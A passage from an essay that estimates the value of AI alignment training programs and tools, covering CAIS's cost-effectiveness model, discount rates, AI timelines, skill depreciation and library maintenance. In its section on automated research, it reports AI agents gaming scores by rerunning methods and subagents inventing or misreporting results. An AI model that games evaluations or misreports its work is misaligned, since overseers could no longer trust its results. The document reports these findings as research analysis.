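Several readers wanted more than that. One could find no explanation of how many people the workshop and social had "converted". A modeler described the procedure, called it far from perfect, and said that in future CAIS would rather survey participants before and after an event. They added that the comparison between professional programs didn't rely very heavily on conversions, since the assumed change in relevance differed between programs by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differed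 by a factor of about 20. The reader replied that the small difference in conversions was itself an assumption, and that the ranking would change if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials. The reader is right, and the line of code behind the social shows how little it would take to change the ranking.

Other readers were confused by the baselines, in which one scientist produces 84 years of research in one year. The modeler explained that this imaginary scientist is 10 times as able as the average researcher and switches from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which has relevance 10. Multiplying these gives 100. Discounting over the year lowers that to about 90, and productivity slightly below peak lowers it to 84.

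The explanation of the PhD student's 8.7 is weaker. The modeler multiplied 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for researcher type, 5 years and 0.5 for discounting, which gives 12.5, and said that correcting the rough numbers would lower this to 8.4. But at a 20% discount rate, the average discount factor over five years is 0.6, which raises the product to 15. Productivity and any remaining adjustments would have to average about 0.29 to produce 8.7.

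The scientist's ability weight of 10 is harder to defend. A reader found that every ability setting in the parameter files was 1 and asked where the 10 came from, but nobody answered. The 10 must enter somewhere, because without it the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. CAIS says that Atlas and MLSS compare poorly with funding researchers directly, but if the scientist had average ability, MLSS would be slightly ahead at 19 per $1 million and only Atlas would be behind. CAIS also doubts that anyone can identify exceptional ability among students in advance, and gives its student participants ability weights between 0.9 and 1.5. A funder may well be able to pick an outstanding scientist from a publication record, but then the comparison is between an unusually good hire and an ordinary cohort.

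CAIS itself estimates that switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a program's result by a factor of 1,000. So a funder shouldn't take a ninefold gap between two programs seriously when their relevance figures are guesses. Gaps that come from cost are more reliable, because costs are known.

### Why CAIS discounts later research by 20% a year

The time discount had an especially large effect on the totals. CAIS chose a rate of 20% mainly because new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Early work attracts later entrants, and a good researcher in a field of three people can influence its direction far more than one in a field of 300. CAIS suggests that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. It considers even a 30% rate plausible.

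At a 20% annual discount rate, a year of research that begins in eight years is worth 0.8⁸ = 0.168 of a year that begins now, so it takes about six such years to match one today. Eight years is roughly how long an undergraduate entering the third year of college takes to finish a PhD. In the imaginary program for ten undergraduates, applying the 20% rate alone reduces the yield from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9.

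Someone could also believe that later research is worth more, because the most useful safety work needs more advanced models or better concepts. If each year of waiting adds 20%, a year of research that begins eight years from now is worth 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 years of research today. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of an undergraduate's future research. CAIS found that the ranking of student and professional programs depends on the discount rate, and that undergraduate stipends rank best when the rate is very low.

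The argument from growth is strongest for topics that hardly anyone works on yet. It is weaker for a subfield like interpretability, which already has hundreds of people and several training programs competing to supply more. Because findings go stale quickly, a study of next year's models may also stay useful for longer than a study of this year's, which counts somewhat against a high rate. A single rate for all alignment research is therefore hard to justify, and a funder would do better to use a higher rate for new topics than for crowded ones.

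### Converting Arb's cost per researcher

The discount rate also limits how many QARYs one researcher can be worth. Sam Holton, who worked on the Arb study of AI Safety Camp, assumed in the comments under it that each added researcher costs $30,000 and does 10 quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of research. That is 10 QARYs per $30,000, or about 333 per $1 million, which is close to CAIS's figure of 340 for undergraduate stipends. Holton thought it was similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, but CAIS's final figure for MLSS is 19.

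The assumption of 10 discounted years fails in any case. At a 20% rate, a career that starts today and never ends is worth

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

years. A reply pointed this out, and also that CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Ten calendar years come to (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/0.2 = 4.46 discounted years, which gives about 149 QARYs per $1 million. The exchange went on to assume that half of the camp's new researchers become scientists and to ignore the engineers, which brings the figure to about 75. If newcomers take three years to enter the field, it falls by almost half again, to about 38.

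On these assumptions, an added researcher is worth 4.46 × 0.5 × 0.512 = 1.14 QARYs. Across Arb's full cost range of $6,000 to $60,000, the camp would yield between 190 and 19 QARYs per $1 million. These figures assume a relevance of 1. If alumni worked on topics that CAIS rates as highly as trojans, all the figures would be ten times as large and the camp would probably beat the stipends. The comparison therefore depends on the relevance weight, which is the most disputed weight in the CAIS model and can't be settled with Arb's data.

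### The 80,000 Hours alternative

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, used a similar unit before CAIS did. In 2019 it adopted discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs), which count the productive years of a career, weight them by impact and discount them for time. It wanted a single figure that a charity could use the way a company uses revenue. 80,000 Hours based its estimates mostly on case studies of particular people, whereas CAIS modeled programs from assumptions about typical participants.

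The person who ran 80,000 Hours' impact evaluation later called the DIPY the closest they had come to such a figure, and listed its faults. It lagged events by years and took hundreds of hours to produce. Different evaluators gave the same case different scores, and so did the same evaluator at different times. Staff usually interviewed the people concerned, who may have wanted to please them. The case studies had to stay private, and the measure captured only a small part of what the organization did.

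In the same year, 80,000 Hours also began to count a simpler event, the criteria-based plan change. Someone made such a change if they took a different job or course of study and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Its 2022 user survey found 266 such changes among 1,021 people who said it had increased their impact. If respondents judged these chances correctly, 80,000 Hours caused at least 80 of the changes. Evaluators considered only 19 of the 266 to be among the most impressive.

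The former head of evaluation at 80,000 Hours denied that the organization had retired the DIPY, but it had last analyzed top cases in depth in 2020, and it now weighs several kinds of evidence. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours cites the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community as a sign of its influence. It is unclear whether anyone there still calculates DIPYs. The experience suggests that a training program should collect simple counts with an explicit counterfactual question before spending time on weights.

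### What short AI timelines do to the ranking

Short timelines can matter much more than CAIS implies by mentioning them only as one more reason for a high discount rate. If AI systems become capable enough to transform the world within a few years, alignment research that starts afterwards may come too late to affect how the transition goes. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when this will happen.

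A comparison of programs can account for timelines by multiplying the value of each future year by the chance that transformative AI (TAI) hasn't arrived yet. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* shows the simplest way to turn a forecast into a yearly probability. If there is an even chance of TAI within *T* years and the yearly probability is constant, the chance that a year passes without TAI is 0.5^(1/T). For *T* = 5 this is 0.87, so the yearly probability of TAI is 13%. With CAIS's yearly discount factor of 0.8 included, each year of delay multiplies the value of research by 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.70.

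The table applies this to CAIS's undergraduate stipends and its trojan prize, which score almost the same when timelines are ignored. The assumptions are that research after the transition is worth nothing, that all the benefit of the stipends starts in eight years, and that the benefit of the prize starts now. Some stipend holders would contribute sooner, so the table somewhat undervalues the stipends.

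| Even chance of transformative AI within | Value of a research year begun in 3 years | Begun in 8 years | Stipends, QARYs per $1M | Trojan prize, QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timeline included | 0.51 | 0.17 | 340 | 390 |
| 24 years | 0.47 | 0.13 | 240 | 350 |
| 10 years | 0.42 | 0.10 | 150 | 310 |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 0.06 | 74 | 260 |
| 2 years | 0.18 | 0.01 | 10 | 180 |

With a 24-year timeline, the two programs remain comparable. With a five-year timeline, the prize is worth about three and a half times as much per dollar as the other program, and with a two-year timeline, 18 times as much. Mentorship programs fall between the two, usually nearer the prize, because many of their participants could take a research job within a year. Organizers who worry about short timelines can also change whom they admit. Among CAIS's student programs, the university group did best at very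 high discount rates because some of its members were PhD students already doing research.

If each year of waiting makes research 20% more valuable, later research is still worth slightly more on a five-year timeline, which discounts value by a factor of 0.87 per year, because 1.2 × 0.87 is just above 1. Research today is worth more only if the timeline is shorter than about 3.8 years. Two funders with the same timeline forecast can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to support undergraduates if one of them expects research on future models to be much more useful.

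Some organizations have already acted on short timelines. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked its readers to consider whether to aim for earlier impact, whatever cause they work on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. For 2025, 80,000 Hours prioritized connecting its users with roles that help the transition to AGI go well.

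A constant yearly risk is convenient but crude. The GiveWell argument includes this caveat, along with a recommendation to track the chance that no major change has happened by each year. Suppose a funder is sure that the transition will come between four and eight years from now. Research in the next three years then keeps its full value, while research that starts eight years from now, after a PhD, is worthless. On that forecast, the funder has little reason to rush a program that would take two years to place its alumni, but strong reason to avoid one that would take eight.

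## Which skills and habits stay useful when the models change?

Some of what an added researcher learned in the program won't help them in later years, although counting those years toward the program's value assumes that it will. A person who spent twelve weeks of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learned to operate a particular library, probably learned to run experiments more carefully, and may have learned something about which questions are worth asking. The skill with the library probably lost value in 2025, after the DeepMind team's negative result, but work on the linear probes that had beaten SAEs required equally careful experiments.

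### What a short project can teach

The economist Gary Becker distinguished general human capital, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific human capital, which does so only at the employer that provided the training. He used the distinction to explain who pays for training, since a company gains little from teaching skills that its workers can take to a rival. A philanthropic funder cares about the whole field, so it loses nothing when an alumnus changes employer, but it does lose something when researchers abandon the one method an alumnus knows. For alignment training, it makes more sense to call a skill specific if it works only with one method, library or family of models, and general if it carries over to the next.

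Knowing which SAELens settings produce a usable sparse autoencoder, or which layers of a Gemma model to look at, is specific in this sense. Twelve weeks is plenty of time to learn this, because researchers can find out within hours or days whether a setting works. The skill is also useful immediately, since the project depends on it.

Most research engineering skills stay useful when the models change. They include changing one thing at a time, comparing a new method with a simple baseline, logging the settings of every run, writing code that others can rerun, and trying to break a result before publishing it. Kantamneni and Engels tried to break their own result by giving the rival methods the same advantage as their SAE probes, a check that isn't specific to SAEs. A short project can teach these habits if the mentor insists on them.

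Judgment means choosing what to study, deciding what evidence would answer the question, and recognizing when to give up. It is probably the hardest skill to teach in a few months. The mentor or research lead often proposes the topic, so many participants never choose one. Those who do choose get little feedback. In twelve weeks, a participant can see the results of a hundred experiments but choose only one project, and it may take another year to learn whether the question was worth asking. Mentors can help by explaining how they choose topics, but the participant is then relying on someone else's experience.

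It is unclear how much of each kind of skill participants learn. MATS's alumni survey put research and technical skills in one category, so the 32 mentions in that category could refer to any of these kinds.

### How fast technical skills lose their premium

The best measurements of skill depreciation come from the general labor market. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which mentioned some 15,000 skills. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either did not exist in 2007 or had become 20 times as frequent. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had either vanished or become only a fifth as frequent.

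In a comparison of advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation, 29% listed at least one new skill in 2019. In computer and mathematical jobs, the share was 47%. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as the animation software Adobe Flash. The thresholds for "new" and "obsolete" differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that technical workers have to learn new skills more often than they see old ones become useless. About 41% of computing and engineering advertisements listed a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 years of experience.

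Deming and Noray describe the effect on pay with a simple model. A worker's earnings in year *t* of a career are

w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1),

where *w* is the wage the career pays per unit of skill, *H* the skill learned at school, *a* the amount learned in each year of work, and Δ the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose two people start with *H* = 1 and learn 0.1 a year. After five years, the one whose job changes by 2% a year earns 1.5 × 0.98⁵ = 1.36 times their starting pay. If the job changes by 8% a year, the figure is 1.5 × 0.92⁵ = 0.99, so five years of learning have only just made up for what became obsolete.

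Deming and Noray tested the model on US census survey data from 2009 to 2017, covering college graduates aged 23 to 50. Graduates of other subjects who worked in STEM jobs (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) earned nearly 40% more than comparable graduates at the start of their careers, but only 20% more within a decade. A premium that halves in ten years shrinks by about 7% a year, far less than the 20% a year at which CAIS discounts later research. By contrast, computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside those fields had an advantage that grew with age. Perhaps they had learned something general, though Deming and Noray note that they may also have been more able to begin with.

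A funder shouldn't apply the 7% directly to alignment. It describes pay relative to other graduates at a time when everyone's pay was rising. The survey also does not follow individuals, so its 24-year-olds and 50-year-olds are different people who studied decades apart. Alignment methods have changed faster since 2019 than most office software did before then. Wages also reflect what workers do after a skill becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and Tambe, which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash. The programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly learned other technical skills.

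The Flash programmers show that people can lose very little when one of their skills becomes worthless. If an interpretability researcher needs four weeks a year to learn new tools, that takes 8% of a 50-week research year, however useless the old tools have become. Someone who learned only to follow a library's tutorial loses more time, because they may need to start again whenever the tools change.

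Fast-changing work may also lose its most able people. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to have a STEM job at age 24, but no more likely by age 40. In Deming and Noray's model, quick learners gain most from careers where their knowledge accumulates. Alignment researchers may stay for reasons other than pay, but a program that expects its best alumni to stay for decades should check whether they do.

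### What happened when German science lost people and buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing people and losing facilities affected university science departments. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Neither shock was a response to how well a department's research was going, which makes it more plausible that later differences between departments came from the losses themselves.

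When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not persist. If output follows a bell curve, a department in the middle would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists, but only to the 48th after losing the physical capital.

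This suggests that a research group is more than its current equipment and that trained people can be hard to replace. It is much weaker evidence about a twelve-week program, because the government dismissed established scientists who had taken many years to train and could train others. The harm from losing a professor is not a measure of the benefit from adding a newcomer. The persistence of that harm also doesn't show that the scientists' technical skills lasted, because a department that loses its leading people may also lose its ability to attract students and recruits.

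The comparison with buildings is a poor guide to the value of software. Rebuilding the laboratories cost money, and departments in the 1930s needed less specialized equipment than researchers who train large models today. Waldinger also compares losses of equal percentage rather than equal cost. If replacing 10% of the scientists cost ten times as much as replacing 10% of the buildings, a dollar spent on buildings could have restored more output in the short run, even though losing the scientists did four times as much damage.

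### AI agents with a measurable goal

In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested what happens when software can do one kind of alignment research itself, which evidence about German professors or Flash programmers cannot show. Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was a project of the Anthropic fellowship.

The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. The agent then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score measured how much of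 the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

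Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost about $130 over that time, excluding the computing for their experiments, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

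Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, as the agents constantly did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while humans proposed at most seven ideas for any one failure. If all the ideas came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0 above it. So the agents could have won just by making more attempts. That should not reassure people whose job is to propose and test such methods, because the attempts are cheap.

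Another experiment suggests that one more idea from an experienced researcher adds little to what the published literature already offers. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each, and these scored about the same as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents working together a different human idea did not help either. However, the agents still depended on earlier human work, because they had all read the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, and in a single trial without the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

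The agents also depended on people to define success. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, checked the benchmarks and set the rules. These choices mattered because methods that the agents optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize. If nobody had discovered a failure or learned to measure it, the agents would have nothing to optimize. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

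### AI agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

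Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote papers with code to reproduce every result. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 surveyed collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

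The agents had sensible first ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too quickly. The agent with the tabular question ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent used half of its $3,000.

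AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without reconsidering the project. In the persona study, the agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method only after a reviewer demanded stronger experiments, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. A person with good habits would have run that comparison earlier.

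Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the software OpenAI built for it. It found a more realistic dataset but used its whole budget in just over two days, and also produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

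*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The figures count a brief reminder and a correction that saved the whole task equally, as one intervention each. They also come from a company that wants to build an automated researcher, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. A more concrete sign of change is that attendance has fallen this year at the office hours where several OpenAI teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

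### Do engineering habits lose value faster than judgment?

There is a reasonable case that judgment stays useful when the models change. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents completed the engineering but failed at judgment. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents succeeded after people had made the main judgments about what to measure. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

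Suppose a project takes 80 hours of engineering and 20 hours of deciding what to do. Someone who makes the same decisions in half the time saves 10 of the 100 hours, or 10%. If agents reduce the engineering to 8 hours, the same person saves 10 of 28 hours, or 36%. On this view, a program that mostly teaches people to write training code is preparing them for work that will soon take little time, and AI that can easily rewrite software makes the problem worse.

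But judgment can go out of date too. A fellow who learned to recognize promising projects from researchers working on sparse autoencoders in 2024 may have had to unlearn some of that, though the lesson about baselines lasted better. The experiment with human starting ideas is also evidence that judgment isn't especially valuable, at least when the goal is measurable, because having experienced people choose the direction made no visible difference.

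AI systems may also learn to judge research. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found real flaws, and companies could train agents to satisfy such reviewers. It is still unclear how good the reviewers are, because both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

People also need engineering knowledge to supervise agents. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 methods and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had mostly just rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anyone who has compared repeated runs of one experiment would know to look for this. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent caught all five, but a person had to think of explicitly instructing it to double-check the subagents' work.

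Much of a researcher's judgment probably comes from having done the engineering. For example, a researcher learns to distrust a perfect score after finding a leak in their own test data. If agents do all the experiments, newcomers may never make the mistakes that would teach them this. A program could therefore have participants run some experiments by hand, even when an agent would be faster.

The evidence best fits a division within research engineering. Writing code, repairing environments and keeping logs are losing value quickly because agents already do them well. But the agents given an open question were bad at the habits of choosing a fair baseline, collecting enough data and trying to disprove their own results. A fellow is therefore likely to learn something more durable by building a benchmark or checking an agent's claims than by mainly implementing a mentor's method.

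How much of the value of a fellow's training remains after a few years depends on how quickly each part loses value. Suppose that when a program ends, one method accounts for 20% of the value of what a fellow learned, engineering for 50% and judgment for 30%. If these lose 50%, 25% and 5% of their value each year, respectively, 49% of the total remains after three years, and judgment accounts for just over half of that. If engineering instead loses value as slowly as the pay premium for STEM jobs does, 69% remains and engineering is still the largest part. The shares and all the rates except the STEM one are invented, and the calculation assumes that the fellow learns nothing after leaving. A program could replace some of these guesses by asking alumni each year which parts of their training they still use and how much time they spent learning what replaced the rest.

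## What is a reusable tool worth, and for how long?

A fellow's skills help the field only through their later work, but a published tool can save time for people its makers never meet. A funder can measure a tool's worth in four ways, and the results for the same tool can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

Replacement cost is the cost of building the tool again. If a library took 300 hours to write and a programmer costs $50 an hour, its replacement cost is $15,000. This is fairly easy to estimate, but the figure is the same whether a thousand people use the library or nobody does. It also goes up if the code is longer than it needs to be.

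A tool's use value is usually calculated as the number of users times the hours each one saves times their hourly wage. If 40 people each save 25 hours at $50 an hour, a software library has a use value of $50,000. Estimating the hours saved requires guessing what each person would have done without the library. The formula also leaves out research that nobody would have attempted without it, and counts an hour saved on a pointless study the same as an hour saved on an important one.

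Dependence is the number of later papers and software packages that build on the tool. Anyone can check this count against public records, but it doesn't show how much each one relied on the tool, and it misses people who use the tool without citing it. For example, *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (Dorantes-Gilardi et al., 2025) found that on average 41.1% of the articles linked to a biobank (a store of human samples and medical data) cited none of its reference papers.

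A tool's causal effect is the later research that happens only because the tool exists. It is the equivalent of p₁ − p₀ for a training program. Funders care about this effect most, but it is also the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison with similar research done without access to the tool.

### How far replacement cost and use value can diverge

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimated that the open-source packages companies use most would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite once. The researchers counted the lines of code in each package, converted lines into working hours with a standard model called COCOMO II, and priced the hours using data on programmers' wages, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*.

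*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) estimates use value as what it would cost if every company that uses a package had to write its own. The estimate is $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times the replacement cost, within a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the data came from a census of the open-source code inside companies' products and a second dataset about the code in their websites.

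Companies would never actually spend $8.8 trillion to replace open source software. The world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so they would have had to more than triple their budgets. Many would buy a commercial product or do without. Nagle, quoted in Open Path's *Questioning the value of open source software*, explains that the $8.8 trillion figure applies if open source does not exist at all. The $4.15 billion figure applies if the packages vanish but open source survives, so that one rewrite serves everyone. The article also mentions that the Linux Foundation sponsored the research.

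A funder considering one alignment tool is much closer to the first situation. If the tool disappeared, open source would still exist, and someone would probably write and share a substitute. The loss would be the cost of one rewrite plus whatever all the users lost during the delay. Most tools also matter much less than the total suggests, since about 3,000 programmers account for over 93% of the replacement cost and 96% of the use value.

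A smaller example shows how much these estimates depend on the assumed alternative. Rosemberg, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Benefits of Open Science*, a report by the consultancy Technopolis for the scientific publisher PLOS, valued WorkflowHub, an online registry where scientists share the step-by-step programs they use to analyze data. They classed 1,140 of these workflows as complex and 146 as simple, and assumed that a complex one takes 180 hours to write and a simple one 8 hours. At £20.79 an hour, the replacement cost is

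(1,140 × 180 + 146 × 8) × £20.79 ≈ £4.29 million.

WorkflowHub had recorded 1,022,732 downloads, or about 795 per workflow. Multiplying £4.29 million by 795 gave a use value of £3,412 million. This assumes that everyone who downloaded a workflow would otherwise have written it from scratch, which Rosemberg and colleagues call a strong assumption. Under other assumptions about writing time, the total was as low as £722 million.

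The registry had 1,179 registered users. If they had made all the downloads, each would have saved £2.9 million, or 69 years of the average salary in the calculation. People who never registered may have made most of the downloads, in which case the number of users is unknown. The multiplication also assumes that simple and complex workflows are equally popular. If every download were a simple workflow, the use value would be £170 million.

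The same report treats R, a free programming language for statistics, more cautiously. It starts with an estimated 2 million users and a price of £750 for commercial alternatives, then assumes that only 10% to 50% of the users would have bought one.

| What was valued | Cost to create or recreate | Use value | Assumption about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used open-source packages | $4.15 billion | $8.8 trillion | Every company would rewrite every package it uses |
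| WorkflowHub's contents | £4.29 million | £3,412 million | Every download replaces a workflow written from scratch |
| BLOOM, an open language model | $9 million | $2.3–7.9 billion | Every download leads to 5 or 100 hours of use, worth $20 an hour |
| R | Not estimated | £150–748 million | 10–50% of users would pay £750 for a substitute |

The method used for R suits alignment tools best because it requires the funder to state what share of users would have paid for or built an alternative.

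### Why downloads and stars are weak evidence

Download counts are a popular measure of a tool's use because package websites record them automatically, but they can be far too high or too low. An automated testing system may download a library again every time a programmer changes the code, while a researcher who downloads it once may use it every day for a year.

Rosemberg and colleagues think their estimate is probably conservative, because people can also run workflows online without downloading them. They cite Galaxy Europe, which has 163,521 workflows that users have run 600,255 times, or fewer than four runs per workflow. If WorkflowHub's workflows had saved people from writing their own only that often, their use value would be about £16 million instead of £3.4 billion. The comparison is rough, because Galaxy Europe probably hosts many workflows that people wrote only for themselves,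 but it shows how much a use-value estimate can change when it counts runs instead of downloads.

Stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, are even weaker evidence. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, and few people remove it when they stop using a project. A funder can learn from stars that people have heard of a tool, but would learn much more by surveying users about when they last ran it and what they would have done without it.

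### What happened when biologists could order the materials

The best causal evidence comes from biology. Biological resource centers store research materials such as cell lines and microorganisms, check that they are correctly labeled, and send them to scientists on request. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, the economists Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied 108 published articles whose materials suddenly moved from less accessible collections to the largest such center, the American Type Culture Collection. They compared these articles with 108 similar ones whose materials did not change in accessibility.

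MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations of the first group rose by between 57% and 135% after the move. The gain was 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones. Access to the materials may have mattered more when readers had less reason to trust the result.

*A Penny for your Quotes?* (Furman and Stern, 2007), an earlier presentation of the project, separated the effect of depositing materials from scientists' tendency to deposit materials from important work. Articles linked to the center already received 2.08 times as many citations as their controls, and after the deposit their citations rose by a further factor of 1.91. Simply comparing deposited articles with others would have put the center's effect at about fourfold, when the deposit itself had roughly doubled citations. The rise in citations did not begin before the deposit, which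 supports the view that the deposit caused it.

Furman and Stern also compared the cost of a deposit with that of new research. On a high estimate, a deposit cost $10,000 and added 8 to 37 citations over five years, or $270 to $1,240 per citation. University biology departments spent at least $2,400 on research per citation. The presentation concludes that deposits were 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as another experiment, although dividing $2,400 by the costs per citation gives about 2 to 9.

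Citations are an imperfect measure of scientific progress, and a deposit is only useful if someone has already done research worth building on. Still, the study compares paying for another project with making the results of an earlier one easier to use, a choice alignment funders often face.

### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and becoming frustrated with the tools available to independent researchers. The library runs an open language model, records its activations at any point, and lets researchers change or remove them as the model runs. Nanda modeled much of it on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool he lost access to when he left.

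ARENA uses TransformerLens to teach interpretability, and Callum McDougall, who created that part of the course, calls the library invaluable. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, a commenter counted over 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That count is a better sign of use than the library's stars, which numbered 954 in May 2024 according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. But some of the repositories may be abandoned, and the count excludes private code.

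By 2024, proposed changes to the library were waiting a long time for a reply. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, became its part-time maintainer that April and reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he merged about 30 of these changes in a month. One of the most common complaints he heard was that the library did not support the model someone wanted to study.

The design caused this, because each new type of model had to be rewritten inside TransformerLens, and any difference from the original could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the solution, which took more than a year. The library now keeps the original version of each model and connects to it through a small adapter. Version 2 launched with support for about two dozen model families, and version 3 launched in April 2026 with support for 48 architectures and some 9,000 individual models. Jonah Larson had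 taken over as main maintainer in February because Meyer needed to step back.

Users also had to do some work. TransformerLens has instructions for moving code to the new version, which no longer adjusts a model's weights automatically when it loads them. To reproduce older numbers with the new loader, researchers need to turn the adjustments back on. Code that works only with older models can stay as it is for now, but Larson intends to remove the old loader in the next major version.

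In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a colleague, or $30,000 in total to keep the project going for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the first two months and disclosed that his own projects would benefit. At $5,000 a month, a full year of Meyer's work would cost $60,000, slightly more than MATS spends on stipends and computing for two fellows. An engineer with nearly 15 years of experience could probably earn much more elsewhere, so replacing Meyer at market wages would cost more.

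A break-even calculation doesn't require a full estimate of use value. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the $30,000 grant equals 200 hours of researcher time, so it breaks even if maintenance saves 500 dependent projects an average of 24 minutes each. Only the savings from maintenance count, because the existing version would have kept working with older models. Even so, the 24-minute threshold is low enough that the grant looks likely to be worthwhile.

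The 2026 release would also allow a study like Furman and Stern's. TransformerLens gained support for thousands of models at once, so a researcher could check whether interpretability papers about those models increased more afterwards than papers about models it already supported. The maintainers probably gave priority to models that people were asking for, which would make the effect look too large. Comparing the two groups' publication trends before the release would help detect this.

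### Inspect

Inspect is a framework for testing language models. It handles the parts that most tests share, such as sending prompts, giving the model tools and grading its answers. The UK AI Security Institute released it as open source in May 2024. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes Inspect's aim as providing a common technical base for researchers, governments and companies that provide frontier models.

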